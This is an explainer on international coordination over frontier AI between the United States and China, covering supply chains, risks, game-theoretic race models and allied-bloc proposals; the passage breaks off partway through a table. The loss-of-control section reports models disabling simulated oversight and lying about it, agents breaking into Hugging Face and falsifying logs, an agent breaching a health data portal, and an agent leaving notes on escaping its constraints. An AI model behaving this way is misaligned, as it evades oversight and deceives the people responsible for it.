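# International coordination over frontier AI development between rival states

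## What rival states would be coordinating on

International coordination over frontier AI means the agreements, shared rules and joint projects through which states try to manage the most capable artificial intelligence together. It is hardest between the United States and China, because they are racing to build the technology and would both suffer from some of the ways it could go wrong. Their leaders have nonetheless begun to talk. Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).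 Most proposals try to accommodate both positions or argue that one of them must be abandoned.

### The systems and what it takes to build them

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. A general-purpose system can write code, answer science questions and operate a computer, unlike a system that only plays chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, describes how developers make such a system. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a program with many layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy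 of them and enough hardware can run the model. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Finally, developers add tools such as memory and web access, which let the model work as an agent that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

Pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that assembling the resources for a leading system from scratch, including the expert staff, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most policy debates treat compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, as the scarce resource. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Newer "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per use,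 so a country needs chips to use AI widely as well as to train it. The chips sit in data centres, and Bengio and colleagues write that shortages of energy or data could slow progress before 2030.

Catching up takes fewer resources than leading. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, but it spreads frontier capabilities even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights private. Other owners release open-weight models, which nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove more easily. Control over chips may therefore determine which country leads, but not who obtains a system capable of doing damage.

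Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and no such system is known to exist. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American official who says "SI" may only mean a chatbot. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls its talks with Beijing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry calls the same talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

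### Who builds frontier AI and who supplies the builders

A few private companies build most frontier AI. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and analysts disagree about how far these trail the American companies. Companies in France, Canada and South Korea also make general-purpose models. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, said that part of the senators' difficulty was that government does not develop this technology. This also complicates diplomacy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing could warn each other of serious AI incidents only if each first required its own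 companies to report them.

The companies depend on a supply chain that neither country controls alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces it for the four leading American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates the logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculating. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package. The main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then became memory. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were consuming nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers, because phones and personal computers need those too.

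Further upstream, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is a leading maker of equipment that deposits and etches material on the wafer. MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* gives China 5 per cent of chip design and 2 per cent of manufacturing equipment. Those shares may already be too low, since the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC are growing quickly inside Chinese factories, according to DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?*. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that the United States and friendly states also control many lesser-known inputs.

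This geography gives Washington its main lever, export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. The controls also affect foreign companies. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls in effect closed that market. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, and the Commerce Department had just moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said few Chinese orders for the H200 had come in, as China tries to build its own chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan therefore have a say in any arrangement that works through hardware, although none of them has a frontier developer.

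### Four fears

Governments have at least four reasons to worry about frontier AI, and the four recommend different things.

A rival might gain a decisive military or economic lead. Mitre asked the senators what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. A state with such a model might find and exploit enough holes in an enemy's defences to carry out what he called a "splendid first cyber strike". He also described a slower route, in which armed forces adopt AI at scale and upset existing balances, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search for them. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the same month that Chinese companies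 might pull ahead, while also calling for slower development.

People might also lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer correct or stop it when it acted against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say it requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has been deployed where it has the access to cause harm. In experiments, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 could not sustain such behaviour over long periods in the real world. They also report that experts are widely split: some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour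 or doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities.

The evidence has since grown. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of a growing imbalance between what AI can do and how reliably people can control it. CNAS (2026) also cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. OpenAI moved to contain the agents behind the break-in, so it falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the agents tried to conceal an attack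 on a real company, whereas the earlier examples of concealment came from laboratory set-ups.

Another risk is misuse by a third party, such as a terrorist group or a criminal gang. Mitre describes AI acting as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to develop dangerous weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Misuse is more advanced in hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups already use AI in their operations, and they cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

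Lastly, one government might mistake an AI accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident involving nuclear command systems. In Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Shashank Joshi, the Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, replied to one such scenario that Washington would be unlikely to wrongly blame China for a cyber incident caused by a non-state group. His point is weaker against LaRoche's case, because a runaway agent from a Chinese company would leave a real trail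 to China.

Only the fear of a decisive lead is wholly about the rival. Each government wants the lead for itself and fears the other getting it, and no agreement can give it to both. Loss of control is the most fully shared risk, since a catastrophe on the scale some experts describe would cross borders. Misuse is mostly shared, because a terrorist could attack either country with a model from anywhere. But it becomes partly a matter of rivalry when the hackers work for a state, or when an American official complains about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks. A mistaken attribution would hurt both sides, but it is dangerous only because they are rivals and expect the worst of each other.

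Easing one fear can worsen another. RAND built a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. The model weighs the benefit of arriving first against the risks of uncontrolled AI, misuse by non-experts and escalation between great powers. Bengio and colleagues add that strategic pressure can lead those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards, so a government that hurries to avoid falling behind may make loss of control more likely. Similarly, secrecy protects a lead but makes an accident harder to explain to the other side. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that this mix of concerns makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

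### What states can agree on, and with whom

Proposals for coordination differ in what the parties agree to do. The least demanding kind is an exchange of information, such as warnings about incidents or methods for testing models. Common standards go further by requiring each party to follow the same rules, but each can still build what it likes. Other proposals limit development itself, for example by capping the compute used in a training run. In joint development, states pool their money, chips and researchers in one project.

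Proposals also differ in who takes part. A bloc is a group of states that pool their advantages in AI and withhold them from a rival. Two rivals may deal with each other directly, as the United States and China now do. A broad coalition brings in many states without waiting for every state to join. One example is the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, which had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its published list includes China but not the United States. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), another example, proposes shared priorities for safety research. Arrangements for all states would normally run through the United Nations.

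The two distinctions together give sixteen kinds of arrangement. In the table below, italics mark things that exist or that governments have announced, and the other entries are possibilities.

| | A bloc | Two rivals | A broad coalition | All states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Allies share test results and intelligence | *US-China channel for AI incidents* | *International AI Safety Report; Singapore Consensus* | *UN scientific panel on AI* |
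| Common standards | Allies align safety rules and export controls | *Human involvement in major military operations* | Shared tests before release | Worldwide safety rules |
| Limits on development | Allies cap their own training runs | A mutual cap or pause | A cap among the states that hold the chips | A universal treaty |
| Joint development | An allied project | A US-Chinese project | A multinational laboratory | A single world project |

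The announced entries are mostly at the top of the table, where states give up the least by agreeing. Even these can be vague. The public account of the military understanding comes from Bessent's interview and does not define a "major" operation. The entries in the right-hand column face open resistance. At the Shenzhen meetings, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

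### Six views

Six views of what rival states should do dominate the debate, and they differ largely in which fear they put first.

- Supporters of an allied bloc want the United States and its partners to stay ahead, keep key technology from China and set the terms from a position of strength.
- Supporters of deterrence expect restraint to come from threats, above all under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.
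- Supporters of limited agreements would let the competition continue and settle only narrow matters from which both sides gain, such as warnings about accidents.
- Supporters of a treaty put loss of control first and want states to limit or halt the development of the most dangerous systems.
- Supporters of multilateral rules look to the United Nations and to coalitions of middle powers, states such as the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea that have influence in AI but no leading developer.
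- Supporters of joint development want states to build frontier AI together, so that the participants share control of it and have less reason to race.

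## Game models of an AI race between states

The six views partly disagree about what a government would do if it expected its rival to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out. A model lists the players, their options and how much each player values each outcome. Its solution is usually an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The solution is only as reliable as the values assumed, and nobody knows the true values for AI, but the models still show which values affect the solution most.

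### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of that case. In this game, each state chooses whether to race (defect) or hold back (cooperate). Each state most prefers to race while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

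In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so mutual cooperation is everyone's first choice. But a hunter who expects someone else to leave does better to chase a rabbit himself. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to defect, which then justifies the suspicions.

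An example with illustrative numbers shows how easily one game turns into the other. Two equal states each decide whether to race for superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, the probability of a disaster, in which each state loses L, is r. Without a disaster, the racer gets 100 and the other state gets 0. If both race, the probability of a disaster is p. Without one, each state has an even chance of getting the 100, so its expected payoff is 50.

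When the other state holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − r) − rL. Restraint is at least as good if that comes to no more than 50, which rearranges to:

r ≥ 50 / (100 + L)

When the other state races, joining in is worth 50(1 − p) − pL. Holding back is worth −rL, since the state that holds back wins nothing and still suffers any disaster. Racing is therefore the better answer to racing if:

50 > p(50 + L) − rL

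The table gives one state's expected payoff for three sets of numbers, all with r = 0.12.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, p = 0.15 | 50 | 76 | −12 | 27.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| L = 400, p = 0.15 | 50 | 40 | −48 | −17.5 | Assurance game |
| L = 400, p = 0.30 | 50 | 40 | −48 | −85 | Restraint is always best |

When L is 100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 27.5 each instead of the 50 they would get from mutual restraint. This changes when L rises above about 317. When L is 400, a state that races alone gets less than it would from mutual restraint, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. If it is also much more dangerous for both states to race than for one to race alone, a state would rather fall behind than join in.

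An assurance game still requires a lot of trust. With L at 400 and p at 0.15, a state should hold back only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. Suppose losing the race has a payoff of −100 instead of 0, perhaps because the loser expects the winner to dominate it. An even chance of winning is then worth 0, and the required confidence rises to about 88 per cent.

Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead made catastrophe almost certain. He argues that states cooperate more readily when they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from cheating, lose less from being cheated, lose more when neither cooperates, or have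 better grounds to expect restraint from the other side. A threat of sabotage, as in MAIM, reduces the gains from cheating. Inspections mainly give each side better grounds to expect restraint, and they can do little in a true prisoner's dilemma unless cheating is penalised.

Repetition also makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a betrayal in a later round. It may help less in an AI race. If the winner gained a permanent advantage, the loser would have no later round in which to punish a betrayal.

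### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed its fleet to keep shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Britain and Germany could each feel threatened by the other's ships even if neither wanted a war.

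The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Jervis combines these variables to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
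|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| Postures differ | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warnings | Doubly stable |

Submarine-launched missiles are his example of a weapon with a recognisable purpose. A state can use them to retaliate against cities, but they are of little use against the other side's submarines, so building more of them does not weaken a rival's deterrent.

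Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds holes in software helps both the engineer who patches them and the hacker who exploits them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whichever of them it serves. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. Even for cyber operations, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites one study that finds an advantage for attackers, another that finds one for defenders, and a third in which the balance changes as investment grows.

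Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter as much as the balance itself. Jervis argues that Europe before 1914 would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood how much trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. They expected attackers to win quickly, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise. A government that believes the first superintelligence will decide the rivalry has a similar reason to hurry, even if its belief is wrong.

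### How much safety a racer gives up

In the games described so far, a state either races or does not. Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended it.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

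Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also costs ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now runs the extra risk when it does. Setting gain equal to cost gives the equilibrium:

s = μ / (en)

The teams choose complete safety if μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with e and n. It falls as μ grows, because cutting corners then does less to make up for a lack of skill.

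Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. To overtake the leader, the second team must lower its safety to slightly less than s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays more when s is above Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead must accept low safety to keep it.

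For two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 2, the model gives a probability of disaster of zero if neither knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With full knowledge, the leading team takes big risks whenever the top two are close in capability, which happens more often. When enmity is low and μ is small, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but it is always safest when no team knows any capability.

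### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins, although research involves a good deal of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted it to two states and made the result uncertain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52.5 per cent chance of winning, so there is little point in cutting corners to get it. With m = 20, the same lead gives an 88 per cent chance.

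More decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In one worked case, with enmity at 0.9, full knowledge is safer until decisiveness, m, reaches about 6, after which it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. The danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in openness therefore depends partly on their assumption that luck plays no role. If a small lead in AI is unlikely to decide the outcome, transparency may make the race safer.

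Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Safety then falls further, because each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases, which support it unevenly. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. But the Soviet Union could not have proved them, and an honest count in 1957 would have shown two states at a similar stage. In the model, that situation is dangerous when both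 states know it. South Africa fits the model better. It built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not race to catch up because they did not know how far behind they were.

### The state that falls behind

In a working paper, Stafford and colleagues ask when a state would use a dangerous technology before understanding it. In their model, two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state may wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and certain to work. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

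When the two are level at the second stage, a state that waits has an even chance of losing later, so it expects −e/2. It could try the weaker version now. Call the chance that this causes a disaster δ, and the chance that nothing happens and the race goes on σ. Trying is then worth −δ − σe/2, and waiting is at least as good when:

e(1 − σ) ≤ 2δ

Below that limit, both states wait until the technology is safe. Somewhat above it, a state that is behind still waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than a wide gap. Well above it, the state that is behind does not wait, because it knows it will probably lose if it is careful, and its crude version of the technology has a fair chance of working. A wide gap is then more dangerous than a tie, because a state that had caught up could achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the lagging state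 to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

This result requires strong enmity and a capable laggard, and it holds under specific conditions on the other risks. The model also leaves out the possibility that a laggard gives up for good, and when there are several equilibria, its results describe the least dangerous one. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a larger lead always makes the world safer. A lead so large that the other state has no realistic chance might make the race less dangerous, but that state could be at its most reckless while the lead is still growing to that size.

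*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with similar results, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led participants to choose unsafe development, and their attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the rival. The participants were also individuals playing a game, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments.

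Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can raise the total risk, because making the technology a little safer can lead both states to use it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. Above that the laggard waits, and above about 20 per cent the leader waits too. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it anyway, further improvements reduce the risk.

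A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), examines a possible way out of the race, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. This deal can be self-enforcing, but if pre-eminence is very valuable, it works only when the gap between the two states is neither very small nor very large.

### Races that can slow down

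In the newest models, racers can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance until they stop for good, and note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further. A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from another step exceeds the risk of losing everything. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk exceeds that gain, because each knows that if it stops then, the other will notice and prefer to stop too. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

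In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on trust, because each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster detection can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm then loses little by letting the other stop first, and if both wait for that, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem.

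Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms pause and start again while safety research catches up at a fixed speed g. (Full speed for AI development is 1.) Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety. If joint progress at full speed would raise profits at a rate of α − β, pacing along the safety limit is worth at least as much to both firms as racing when:

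effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would give racing from the safety limit the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. As an illustration, if racing together raised profits by 5 per cent a year and safety moved at 60 per cent of full speed, pacing would be worthwhile once the effective hazard reached 2 per cent a year. This does not guarantee that either firm would stick to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and that racing is no longer one at high risk. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast research does not remove the racing equilibrium.

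In the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind keeps going at full speed, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safety limit and then waits until safety or its rival catches up. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept this strategy, because the leader lets its lead shrink, and Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep theirs.

Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide new systems before releasing them, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Although Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, they studied a single decision that rivals could not respond to, so a team could use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how hard it had to push. When racers can respond to each other, seeing that a rival has slowed down gives them a reason to slow down too. An arrangement that shows whether the other side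 is keeping to a limit, without revealing exactly how strong it is, would give racers more of that reason to slow down and less of the pressure to push harder.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments directly and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each government chooses between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the advantage of winning ranges from none to total. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption, and a government that put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

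### How well the models fit

A state is more than one player, because a government that decides to hold back must also make its companies do so, and their incentives can differ from its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms counted the losses to everyone else. A government that does count them might be in an assurance game while its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival can infer little about the next government from the restraint of the current one.

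A race may also have more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With many independent projects, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. But few of those projects could afford to train a leading system, so modelling the race with two main players is a reasonable simplification for now.

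The payoffs are harder to defend. *Against racing to AGI* points out that only their order matters in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, and argues that supporters of racing have the order wrong because they overrate the prize and underrate the risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also disputes that racing without safety measures makes a country more secure. Supporters reply that superior power has often deterred attack. Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and their colleagues all assume that losing is never worse than a disaster, so their results don't cover a leader who would rather risk extinction than live under a rival.

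The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs, and one government's optimism about the risk is enough to start a race that the other does not want. In the worked example, suppose p is 0.15 and one government believes that a disaster would mean a loss of 100, while the other believes the loss would be 400. The first races whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects the first to race, it does better to race too.

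Asking the players which game they are in also doesn't help much. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A player in an assurance game would sincerely express this conditional support for a pause, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to express it, in the hope that the others would stop.

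Some critics object to the word "race" because they worry that talk of a race may help to create one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a paper. Jervis found a similar mistake in a 1903 British army memorandum, which compared three possibilities for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds one, Russia builds one, or both do. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

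The effect of describing AI development as a race depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states race whether or not anyone calls it a race. In the assurance game above, a state holds back only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will too. If talk of a race reduced its confidence from 80 to 70 per cent, it would start racing even though neither state's interests had changed.

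The usual reply is that governments are visibly competing. Stafford and colleagues point to American subsidies for domestic chip factories in 2022, tighter export controls the same year and heavy Chinese state investment in chips. The United States was still tightening those controls in November 2026. These policies are good evidence that the two states are competing over chips and the advantages they bring, so "fiction" is too strong a word for the competition as a whole. They are much weaker evidence that either government would accept a serious risk of disaster to reach superintelligence first. A state seeking dominance would buy advanced chips and deny them to its rival, but so would a frightened state that would prefer mutual restraint but does not expect it.

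## The case for a lead held by an allied bloc

Supporters of an allied bloc argue that democracies will be safe if they stay clearly ahead, whether China seeks dominance or merely fears losing, so they do not want to wait to find out which is true. No democracy can be sure of staying ahead alone, because even the American laboratories depend on suppliers in other countries. A bloc that pooled its chips, capital and talent could keep the lead, use some of that time for safety work, and share the benefits with countries that accepted its terms.

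### The entente and similar proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to start automating AI research within a few years, after which progress would be so fast that a lead of months could decide a war. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far better, and he expected the government to eventually take over the work. He argued that a state with a two-year lead could spend several months making its systems safe and still finish first, while a state in a close race would risk losing if it stopped when a test went badly.

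The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. When two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 lets the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.6. Pooling the allies' efforts also helps because it leaves fewer competitors. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters as much as cutting corners (μ = 1), four mutually hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.25, while two choose 0.5.

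Dario Amodei gave the strategy its best-known name, the "entente", in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand that democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

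Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. He proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of AI and promising not to interfere in China's internal affairs. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, would promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably see as a threat to its rule. Beijing would find Aschenbrenner's offer easier to accept, although it would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its promise.

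Amodei has since put more weight on export controls and the time they could give democracies. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled some American ones, he argued that export controls on chips would largely determine whether China could keep pace. A year later, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he opposed selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He reasoned that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period of AI development would probably fall within those years. Denying it chips would therefore give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He also wanted limits on the democracies, and according to The Decoder his central demand was that they use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier",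 he was calling for slower development.

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI, proposed a more detailed bargain in his essay "Chips for Peace", which he discussed on a podcast (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to protect public safety and to sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to using their control of the chip supply chain to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

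Members of O'Keefe's bloc have to accept limits on themselves before they deny anything to others, which makes the denial easier to defend as a safety measure. Their commitments concern how a state handles AI, whatever its form of government, so in principle the same terms could one day apply to China. That would be much harder under Amodei's entente because it has a political purpose.

### What governments have built

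The nearest thing to such a bargain was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule placed every country in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom | Few restrictions |
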